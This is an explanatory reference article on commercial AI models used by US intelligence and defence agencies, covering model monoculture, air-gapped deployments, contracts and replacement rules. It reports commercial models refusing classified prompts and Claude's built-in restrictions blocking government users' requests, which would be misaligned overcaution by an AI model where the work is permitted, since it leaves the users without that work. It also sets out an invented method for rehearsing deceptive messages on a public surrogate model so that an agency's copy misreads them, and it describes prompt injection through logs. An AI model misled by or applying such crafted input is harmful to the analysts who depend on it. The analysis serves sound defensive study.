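# Commercial AI Models in Intelligence Agencies as a Shared Attack Surface

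## What commercial foundation models are and how they could be deceived

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and customers adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies built them for the open market, but American intelligence and defence agencies now also run them on classified networks, alongside commercial tools that find objects in satellite images or translate intercepted speech. Anyone else who can pay, including a foreign intelligence service, can use the same products or something close to them. A foreign service could in principle study the publicly available version of a model, find out what misleads it, and then leave misleading material where an agency will collect it.

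A system's attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can influence it. Agencies that depend on the same model share part of that surface. Analysts in different agencies will often misread a report in different ways, but copies of one model are likely to misread it in the same way, so a deception developed once might work against several agencies. This situation is called model monoculture, a term that also covers models from different vendors that fail in similar ways.

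### Weights, interfaces and classified networks

Most of a model consists of its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on private hardware and inspect its workings. Many leading companies therefore keep their weights secret and sell access through an interface. The customer's software sends text or an image to the company's servers and receives an answer. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download.

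Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller body of material. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer who might train a general model further on radiological images; an intelligence agency might use old intercepts. Developers then add filters, search tools and document stores. So the classified copy on the government's network may behave differently from the public version, even when both started from the same weights.

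An air gap separates classified networks from the internet, but data still enters them through controlled transfers. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a message to a network security mailing list, quotes the standard wording, under which data crosses the gap "only manually, under human control". Practice is a little looser, since some secure networks take in data through one-way devices, or through "guards" that let a message pass only if it meets preset checks.

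The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL), according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Its information technology agency, DISA, sets out the scale in DISA's *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide for vendors:

| Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information |
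| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |

The guide has no IL7, but officials use the label. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that eight companies were cleared for both IL6 and IL7, and calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. For anything above secret, DISA refers customers to the intelligence community's clouds.

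According to the guide, a vendor must keep its IL6 infrastructure entirely separate from everything else it runs, yet DISA expects that infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of the vendor's commercial offering. This expectation concerns cloud infrastructure and does not necessarily apply to the model that runs on it. Still, a vendor that serves both markets has an obvious reason to keep the two products similar, since every difference adds work to build and maintain.

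### What the agencies do with the models, and why they buy

Intelligence agencies use these models mainly because they collect more material than analysts can process. In *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024), Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, named summarisation as the agency's most important use of language models, because no analyst of open sources could digest what it collects in a day. The Aspen Institute (2024) lists triage, translation and transcription among the CIA's uses. At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, this lets analysts triage millions of intercepts and focus only on the relevant fraction. Imagery analysts also have more pictures than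 they can examine, and use vision models to find aircraft, ships or vehicles in them.

The CIA later turned to AI for drafting. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, announced AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgments, edit their prose, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes a report produced with no human involvement. Ellis, however, emphasized that AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

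Of these tasks, triage is probably where a deception would do the most harm. An analyst who doubts a summary can check the original messages, but would not know to look for a message that triage had hidden.

Cost is one reason agencies buy models rather than build them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they note that it requires data, computing power and specialised labour. An agency that wanted to train its own model would have to recruit specialists from the companies that already employ them, and then keep up with new releases. Mulchandani said that models were leapfrogging one another with each release, so the CIA was trying practically all the leading ones, both commercial and open. Two years later, the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, argued that it could not wait for a risk-free approach to new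 technology because no such approach exists, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*.

An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) reported that American officials were acutely aware that generative AI was a poor fit for a trade "steeped in deception". When Bajak asked how such models fit into work meant to pierce an adversary's deception, Mulchandani replied that the human analyst has primacy and that machines do not replicate the judgment of how much weight a report deserves. This answer is reasonable for a report that reaches the analyst, but it is less adequate for the millions of items that software has already sorted.

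A 2024 article in The Stack about Microsoft's air-gapped GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies cited the chief data scientist at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who thought that language models memorise where they appear to reason. That criticism is less convincing now, but deception remains a concern because even a model that reasons very well must reason from the messages it receives, and an adversary may have written them.

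### Intrusion and hostile input

Two quite different things can go wrong with a system of this kind, and an air gap protects against only one of them.

Intrusion means that an outsider gets into the network to steal data or change something. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a recent case. Hackers entered a system that searches public material for intelligence insights. The breach affected at least three agencies: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. People familiar with the matter believed that the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool, but saw no danger to classified material. Separation is meant to stop an intruder who reaches an unclassified system from getting into the secret ones. It also hinders leaks in the other direction, so the agency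 can type secrets into its model without sending them to the vendor.

An adversary can get hostile input to an intelligence agency's model without breaking into the agency's systems. The adversary makes something, the agency collects it, and the agency's own staff or equipment passes it to the model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), a paper on how to analyse the security of AI systems, observes that most adversarial AI techniques assume an attacker who can submit inputs. Defenders of other AI systems can try to limit who submits them, as a bank might by checking its customers, but an intelligence agency spends heavily to collect material that its adversaries can influence. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's own journal, lists the basic work of intelligence as recruiting people with access to foreign decisions, photographing missile sites from orbit, and intercepting the communications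 of plotters. The adversary has a hand in the material collected by each of these methods.

Computer security has a close parallel. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) examines language models that investigate break-ins by reading a cloud service's activity logs. Whoever sends a request to the service chooses the file names and other strings in it, and an accurate log records those strings word for word, so the intruder wrote some of what the model reads. The paper adds that decoys make this worse, because a decoy that accepts files invites the intruder to write text for the defender to read. Its specific concern is prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text for an instruction and obeys it.

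Adversarial inputs, which are signals made to cause a model to err, range from imperceptible alterations to ordinary deception. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a well-known example in which researchers altered the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a study of AI for ships, points out that many defences against adversarial AI ignore conventional spoofing, the faking of an ordinary signal, although it can compromise a system without any sophisticated technique. False messages in an intelligence setting are closer to spoofing than to altered pixels, and a person might well believe them too.

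Because of the air gap, an outsider cannot query the classified copy or see its answers, and so cannot learn directly which deceptions work on it. An adversary could instead test them on the public version, using it as a surrogate model (a stand-in for the real target).

### An invented example

Suppose a country wants to move an armoured brigade to its border without alarming a rival. Its planners assume that the rival intercepts the army's supply messages and uses a commercial language model to summarise each day's intercepts in a page for its analysts. The build-up will produce requests for fuel, ammunition and medical stores. The planners cannot hide all of these requests, so they want them to look like preparations for the yearly autumn exercise.

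The army's deception unit drafts a few dozen false logistics messages, mixes them with copies of genuine ones, and asks the public version of the model for the kind of summary an analyst might want. The first summary flags an order for blood supplies as odd for an exercise. The unit rewrites the messages around that order to give it a mundane explanation, then tries again. After several rounds, the summary describes the whole batch as routine resupply. The unit then transmits the messages over a link it expects the rival to monitor.

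This attack does not require breaking into the rival's network, because the messages come in through the rival's own antennas and cross the air gap by the approved route. A check for malicious software would find nothing, since the messages are plain text in the correct format.

Armies have always sent false messages, but earlier deception planners could not test drafts on the opposing analyst. With a public model, this unit can privately test as many drafts as it likes and keep the ones that work. However, because the messages are tuned to a model, their wording may seem odd to an experienced logistics officer even if the model classifies it as routine. This can protect the rival only if such an officer sees the original messages.

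Intelligence professionals already imagine similar deceptions. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, also published in the CIA's journal, supposes that an adversary feeds American interceptors ten fake telephone calls for every genuine call of intelligence value. That scheme relies on volume, and the adversary needs no knowledge of the interceptors' software. The logistics deception takes fewer messages but requires the adversary to know a good deal about the model that processes them.

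### Five conditions

For the deception unit's plan to succeed, five things have to be true. The rest of the reference tests them.

1. The adversary knows which model the agency uses, or can narrow it down to a few.
2. The adversary can use that model or a close relative. A relative might be an earlier release, a fine-tuned version, or the product of distillation, which is the training of one model on another's outputs.
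3. The deception carries over from the model on which the adversary rehearsed to the classified copy. Researchers call this transfer.
4. The input survives collection. The agency has to pick it up in the first place, and whatever makes it misleading has to come through recording, transcription, translation and filtering intact.
5. No independent check catches it.

The fourth condition is much easier to meet for some kinds of material than for others. A typed message can reach the model almost letter for letter. The panda trick requires control of individual pixels, which an army photographed by a satellite does not have. The army can only change what is on the ground and hope that the effect persists through distance, weather and the camera.

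The fifth depends on what "independent" means. The maritime study recommends comparing radar, optical sensors and the position signals that ships broadcast, so that false data in one conflicts with the others. It contrasts this with running the same data through several models and averaging their answers. The difference is large for the logistics messages, because a second model would read the same false text, while a satellite image of the brigade's empty barracks would not depend on that text. Mulligan similarly proposes checking for fake calls with a human source, who may not know what anyone said on the telephone but does know which calls took place.

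The plan needs all five conditions to hold, so it is more fragile than any one of them suggests. If, for illustration, each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the plan would succeed about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It is doubtful that the conditions are independent, since an agency that announces its use of an open-weight model meets the first two at once. An adversary who cannot identify the model may rehearse on several candidates and keep only the messages that mislead them all. If models from different vendors fail in similar ways, not knowing the exact model matters little. The adversary cannot get around the last condition this way, because rehearsing on the public version doesn't show the deception unit what else the agency has collected.

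## How a commercial language model is installed on a classified network

An adversary who rehearses a deception on a public model relies on the agency's copy behaving the same way. How likely that is depends partly on who prepares the copy, who can change it afterwards, and how soon a newer one replaces it. Agencies disclose little about this, but a dispute over one vendor has made many details public. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which had taken the name Department of War the previous September, moved to expel Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Lawyers for both sides had to explain to judges how Claude ran on the department's systems. The fullest account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

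An installation usually begins with a contract. The vendor's weights then go into a government-only cloud, officials authorise the system, and the agency connects it to classified documents and gives accounts to its staff. Later, a newer model replaces the first. The order can vary. For example, Microsoft had a model running in its top-secret cloud before the intelligence agencies had accredited it.

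### The contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described it as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from most standard federal procurement rules. An agency can also get a model through an intermediary, such as a cloud company or a defence contractor that has built the model into its own software. American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

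A vendor that wants to support classified work also needs security clearance. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance.

The contract settles what the agency may do with the model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon has since decided that it wants no such limits. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 setting out its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered its buyers to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

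The full contracts are not public, although OpenAI has published several clauses of its own.

### The weights and the cloud

Copying a model is easier than running it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it requires racks of specialised chips inside a data centre that only the government uses, and software that works on those chips. Cloud companies own most of that equipment, so a vendor's commercial ties to a cloud company affect which model arrives first.

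A defence official told Defense One that Claude had reached the Pentagon's classified networks ahead of its main rivals largely because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the department's main cloud contract (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). Google ran its Gemini models on its own cloud, and OpenAI was closest to Microsoft. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, government customers had already used two earlier Claude models through Amazon's hosting service.

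Once the vendor hands over the weights, control can pass almost entirely to others. The California court found that Anthropic's part in deployment was "limited to providing the model", either to the Pentagon or to its main contractor. There is no public account of how the files cross the air gap or how they are protected from copying by a cloud company's staff. Agencies also don't announce which public release a classified copy descends from, the fact an adversary would most like to know.

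### Authorisation

Officials check the cloud service and the model separately.

The government approves cloud services at successive levels. In June 2025 Claude received the "High" rating of FedRAMP, the federal government's common scheme for vetting cloud services, and approval for Impact Levels 4 and 5, all of which cover unclassified data. Much less is public about approvals for classified data, although a person familiar with Claude Gov told Nextgov/FCW that it could run in top-secret environments. A system also needs an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official formally accepts the risk of running it on a particular network. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, regards this step as a bottleneck. In a January memorandum, he told officials to accept one another's authorisations more readily and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by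 statute.

Before each new version of Claude went into operational use, the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested its security and independently evaluated its behaviour. The evaluators gave it prompts that imitated real work, then compared its behaviour with baseline results from models and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests and only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

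An agency could discover at this stage that a model is easy to deceive, but only if the test includes messages written to mislead it. A model that correctly summarises a thousand honest logistics messages may still misread a batch of deceptive ones. The Pentagon has not published the test material or the scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test includes deliberate deception.

### Documents and users

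A newly installed model has not been trained on the agency's classified files, so the agency usually supplies relevant passages through retrieval, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the agency's files and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. The agency can also restrict the search to files the analyst is cleared to read, which it could not easily do if the model had been trained on all the files.

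The agency controls retrieval, and the vendor mostly does not see it. Anthropic, for instance, cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. The list of data collections an agency has connected is not public, but the Pentagon wants more of them connected. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's components 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data at every classification level and promised parallel treatment for intelligence data. Any office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. An adversary's false messages would also enter the prompt through retrieval, if the agency had collected and stored them.

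The agency decides who gets an account, and the vendor may set conditions. Anthropic limited Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil project is much broader and aims to give some three million staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score during use, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Who in the government reads them, and how often, is not public.

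### Microsoft's sealed copy of GPT-4

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its cloud for top-secret work. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports a senior Microsoft executive's claim that no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, admitted that his team was not sure how to do it when they started. The model went live on a network that only the US government can reach, with about 10,000 potential users, but the intelligence community still had to test and accredit it.

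In an interview with Nextgov/FCW, which appears in Defense One's *'ChatGPT, plan my top-secret mission'*, Chappell said that the government would have a "private instance" of the model, cut off from the rest of the world. He also said that the model is static, so it can read files but does not learn from them. This keeps the model "clean", in his word, because if Microsoft trained it on analysts' questions, its weights might retain fragments of them, and it might later repeat a secret to someone without clearance for it.

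An air gap does not prevent training, although Defense One gives it as the reason users cannot train the model. With enough chips and the right software, an agency could fine-tune a model inside an isolated network. Microsoft therefore chose to keep the weights fixed in 2024, and another classified copy could be different. The choice also has a drawback, because the model does not learn from its mistakes. If a false report leads to an error, the same report will probably lead to it again unless someone changes the software around the model or replaces the model.

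Microsoft did not explain how closely its copy matched the public version of GPT-4. Defense One reported that the company wanted, in part, to give people on classified systems the same AI tools as office workers elsewhere, which suggests that it had little reason to make the copy very different. However, Manson calls it a "GPT4-based model", which leaves room for some changes.

### Claude Gov

With Claude Gov the vendor advertised the differences. In Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), published that June, the company described a custom set of models that it had built on feedback from government customers and that agencies were already using. It listed four improvements over ordinary Claude:

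- The models refuse less often when they meet classified information.
- They understand intelligence and defence documents better.
- They are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security.
- They interpret complex cybersecurity data better.

A commercial model that finds classified text in a prompt may treat it as a leak and refuse to continue, which would make the model useless to an analyst who works only with classified documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem in 2025, when commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission.

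Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its case against the Pentagon, suggests that the company changed the weights and not only the filters around them, since it describes models "trained for superior handling of classified materials". The amount of training is not public. Given the cost of developing a leading model from scratch, Claude Gov is much more likely to be an adaptation of a commercial Claude than a separate model. The announcement is promotional and gives no test results, so readers can't tell whether "greater understanding" of intelligence documents means a large improvement or a slight one.

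Commercial Claude's safeguards are its training, a usage policy, and real-time filters that can intervene when they detect harm. Claude Gov keeps the training and has a looser policy, but in place of the filters it has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic told the court in its brief that it can influence the model "only prior to operational deployment".

The Pentagon either did not believe this or did not find it reassuring. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a March 2026 memorandum that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He had earlier said he worried that the model might learn what its users were trying to do and stop working, Defense One reported. In August the California court rejected the technical side of this argument. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government did not rebut,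 that a deployed copy cannot change on its own and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

A month later a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two courts reached opposite results, but their technical findings are compatible. Even when a vendor cannot alter a model after delivery, whatever it trained into the weights enters the classified network with them, including refusals and presumably any tendency to misread input that the vendor never noticed.

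The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked for a rehearing on 13 October 2026, and the case was ongoing in November.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own deal on 27 February 2026, the day that President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The deployment's design leaves the vendor with much more control after installation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment, in which models run in data centres and not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board.

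OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the layers of protection around the model. These include classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, which OpenAI runs and updates itself. It promises not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI presents these measures as stronger than a usage policy, and it is probably right about that, since a classifier can at least detect a breach of the rules, while Anthropic had no way of knowing whether one had occurred.

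OpenAI wrote that the design lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, so its software must inspect at least some of the model's inputs or outputs. It is not public whether any OpenAI employee sees classified prompts, or how classifier updates reach an isolated network. If the network is air-gapped, cleared staff presumably have to bring each update across. The description of the design comes entirely from OpenAI, which wrote it while critics were asking why the company had accepted a deal that its rival had refused.

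The agreement also does not cover most of the analysts an adversary would care about. On 2 March OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so the agreement does not cover it either. The deal is therefore good evidence of how a vendor can arrange a classified deployment, but weaker evidence of what intelligence analysts use.

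Predicting a classified copy's behaviour is a slightly different problem for each design. For GPT-4, the main unknown was whether Microsoft had changed anything. Claude Gov received an undisclosed amount of further training. OpenAI's Pentagon models keep their safety training, but the classifiers around them can change while the weights stay the same.

### Replacing the model

Vendors do not patch language models as they patch ordinary software. The California court found that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model that way and has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. The cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the new model before it enters service. Each update therefore repeats the original installation on a smaller scale, and two government rules now set out how it should be done.

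The first is in the January memorandum, under the heading "AI Model Parity". Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He directed the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a schedule with vendors that allows the newest models to be deployed "within 30 days of public release", and he made this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". A vendor that cannot meet this schedule may therefore lose the contract, however good its model is. The rule binds the Pentagon and its intelligence agencies, but not the CIA.

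The Pentagon's 30-day target is short by past standards. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, and Microsoft's top-secret copy went live about 14 months later. Much of that time went into building the isolated system, which later models can reuse. The people who told Defense One that replacing Claude might take from three months to more than a year were describing a change of vendor, which is harder. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed in, work out again how to share data with the intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the substitute behaved as expected. Moving to a newer model from the same vendor should be quicker. There is little public evidence of how often the Pentagon meets its target on classified networks.

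The second rule is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on, block its use, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sums up the demand as no "kill switches" in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

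The word "materially" is open to interpretation. Replacing all of a model's weights is surely a material change, but adjusting one filter may not be. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) omits the word and refers to any entity that might "disable, degrade, or modify" a system without "prior approval", which sounds stricter, but the memorandum is the operative text. In it, the government also promised a classified annex within 90 days, which may define the word but which outsiders cannot read.

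### How the two rules conflict

The two requirements are compatible on paper, because NSPM-11 forbids only changes that the government has not approved, and the government is free to approve a new model within 30 days. The memorandum also calls for the "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", to close the gap between what the public can use and what the agencies have.

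Each new model needs fresh testing before approval because it completely replaces the old weights, so evaluators cannot assume that what they learned about the previous version still holds. If four vendors each released a major model every two months, evaluators would receive a new one about every fifteen days and would always have two in hand. They could examine each one thoroughly and miss the deadline, or meet the deadline with a shorter test. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. An approval given under that pressure would still satisfy the wording of NSPM-11, but evaluators might find few of the model's problems.

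A 30-day delivery deadline also gives a vendor less time to tailor a model, as Anthropic did when it built Claude Gov from customers' feedback and trained it for classified work. The classified copy is therefore more likely to be close to the public release. The approval rule makes it more likely that the copy will stay unchanged, even after the vendor has corrected a weakness in the public version.

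OpenAI's design fits NSPM-11 less well than Anthropic's did, even though the dispute with Anthropic seems to have prompted the rule. Anthropic could not reach the deployed copy, so its design complied automatically. OpenAI reserved the right to update its classifiers as it sees fit. If it tightened one, prompts that used to work might fail, and an official could reasonably call that preventing the use of the system. OpenAI also said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. It made these statements three months before Trump signed the memorandum, and how the two sides have since reconciled them with the memorandum is not public.

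The agencies could reduce the burden by evaluating a model once and sharing the result. NSPM-11 moves toward this by giving the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the Department of Energy 120 days to start joint "data and model exchanges" usable across several separate secure networks. This would avoid much repeated testing, and it would also give analysts at more than one agency the same approved copy.

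## How many suppliers the agencies depend on

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so spreading the work over models from different developers should make a single deception less likely to mislead several agencies. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies spent much of 2026 signing up new vendors, and the official list now looks long, but they probably rely on far fewer models day to day.

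### GenAI.mil

The best-documented case is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini for Government. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Department of War promised more models and gave the platform's security level as IL5, which permits controlled unclassified information but not classified information. Vincent (2026) recalls in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials expected Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to follow soon.

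The other models took most of a year to arrive, and Claude never did. For almost nine months, everyone on GenAI.mil was using Gemini. By early February the Pentagon had counted 1.1 million unique users, and all but one of the military services had declared GenAI.mil their AI platform of choice, DefenseScoop reported. The count reached 1.5 million in June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), and 1.7 million in July, out of a workforce of about three million.

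Sources disagree about when Gemini stopped being the only model on GenAI.mil. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, a July article about the Pentagon's chief AI officer, listed xAI's model as already on the platform. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published in February, suggested that OpenAI was joining several rivals there and put the number of users at three million. In fact, Gemini was still the only model there in February, and three million was the number of people entitled to use the platform. The Pentagon's own statement that month, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, announced a partnership, not a launch.

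According to the official announcements, ChatGPT and Grok both went live on 31 August 2026. Lopez's article for the Pentagon's news service, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, confirms that they launched on the same day. Confusion about the dates probably comes from the long gap between signing and launching. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon signed with xAI around December 2025 and had announced no deployment since. Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February, and OpenAI had expected to finish in early July.

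A former defence official described the preparation to Nextgov as "arduous". The Pentagon has to find computing power, keep track of users' security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. It may therefore take more than six months after a vendor signs an agreement before anyone can use its model.

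Lopez writes that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". The defence official who previewed the launch to Nextgov preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work, and wanted people to choose for themselves. Use has continued to rise. In late September, Graham (2026) reported the new figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The earlier totals counted everyone who had ever used the platform, so two million in one week is a bigger increase than it looks.

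The Pentagon has not published how those users divide among the three models, but Gemini has a large head start. By July, when Gemini was still the only model officially available, users had built more than 100,000 custom agents (assistants set up for a particular task). In June, the Pentagon also began moving data from GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto the platform, and CDAO, the office in charge, started with Gemini (CDAO, 2026). People can switch, but many will stay with the tool that already has their documents and shortcuts.

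GenAI.mil shows how quickly a very large organisation can settle on whichever model is available first. The Pentagon does not use the platform to process secret intelligence, so most of its users are not the analysts an adversary would want to deceive. Edwards reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said it is looking at extending the platform to higher classification levels.

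### The eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced AI agreements for its secret networks (IL6) and its most highly classified ones (IL7). The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said it aimed to prevent "AI vendor lock", in which a customer cannot easily leave its supplier.

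The announcement made the arrangements sound more complete than they were. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract while others were still settling the details. Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation to deploy (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*). In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no contractual details and asked whether all eight had agreed to the same terms (Warren, 2026).

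The eight companies also do quite different things. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described them to CNBC as a mixture of open-source providers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies. He put Microsoft and Amazon in the last group. Sorting all eight by their main business gives roughly this:

| Company | Main business | Models it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develops models | The GPT models behind ChatGPT |
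| Google | Develops models and runs a cloud | Gemini |
| SpaceX | Develops models through xAI, now part of the company | Grok |
| Reflection | Develops models | None released by early July 2026 |
| NVIDIA | Makes AI chips | Its own open-weight models |
| Microsoft | Runs a cloud | Mainly other developers' models, including OpenAI's |
| Amazon Web Services | Runs a cloud | Mainly other developers' models |
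| Oracle | Runs a cloud | Other developers' models |

Of the signatories, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had an established, leading model of their own, and they are the same three developers whose models are on GenAI.mil. Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a startup, when the company had not yet released a model. NVIDIA also backs Reflection, so the two companies' signatures are not commercially independent.

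Some cloud companies supply the same models as the developers. Microsoft, for example, put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its top-secret cloud in 2024. If one agency buys a GPT model from OpenAI and another rents the same model through Microsoft, they have different suppliers and data centres, but a false message that causes the model to give a wrong answer would mislead both agencies.

The list could also undercount the models, since a cloud company can host an open-weight model from a developer that signed no agreement. This is probably part of what Michael meant when he called open source a new effort for the Pentagon. But the announcement names no models, so outsiders can't tell what the eight companies agreed to supply.

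A hardware shortage further limited which models the agencies could use. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report from May, the agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. The newest versions of ChatGPT required NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The classified data centres had too few of these chips, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use those versions. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips, which Congress still had to approve, and began moving $800 million from other budgets to buy computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies faced a long wait, because a cloud company cannot simply turn a commercial data centre into a classified one.

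### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon had started with even fewer suppliers for classified work. DefenseScoop noted in May that, of the four companies the Pentagon originally chose for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic also had models in classified work, through the defence contractor Palantir. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it was threatening to remove the only model it had for that work.

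The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. He then gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses".

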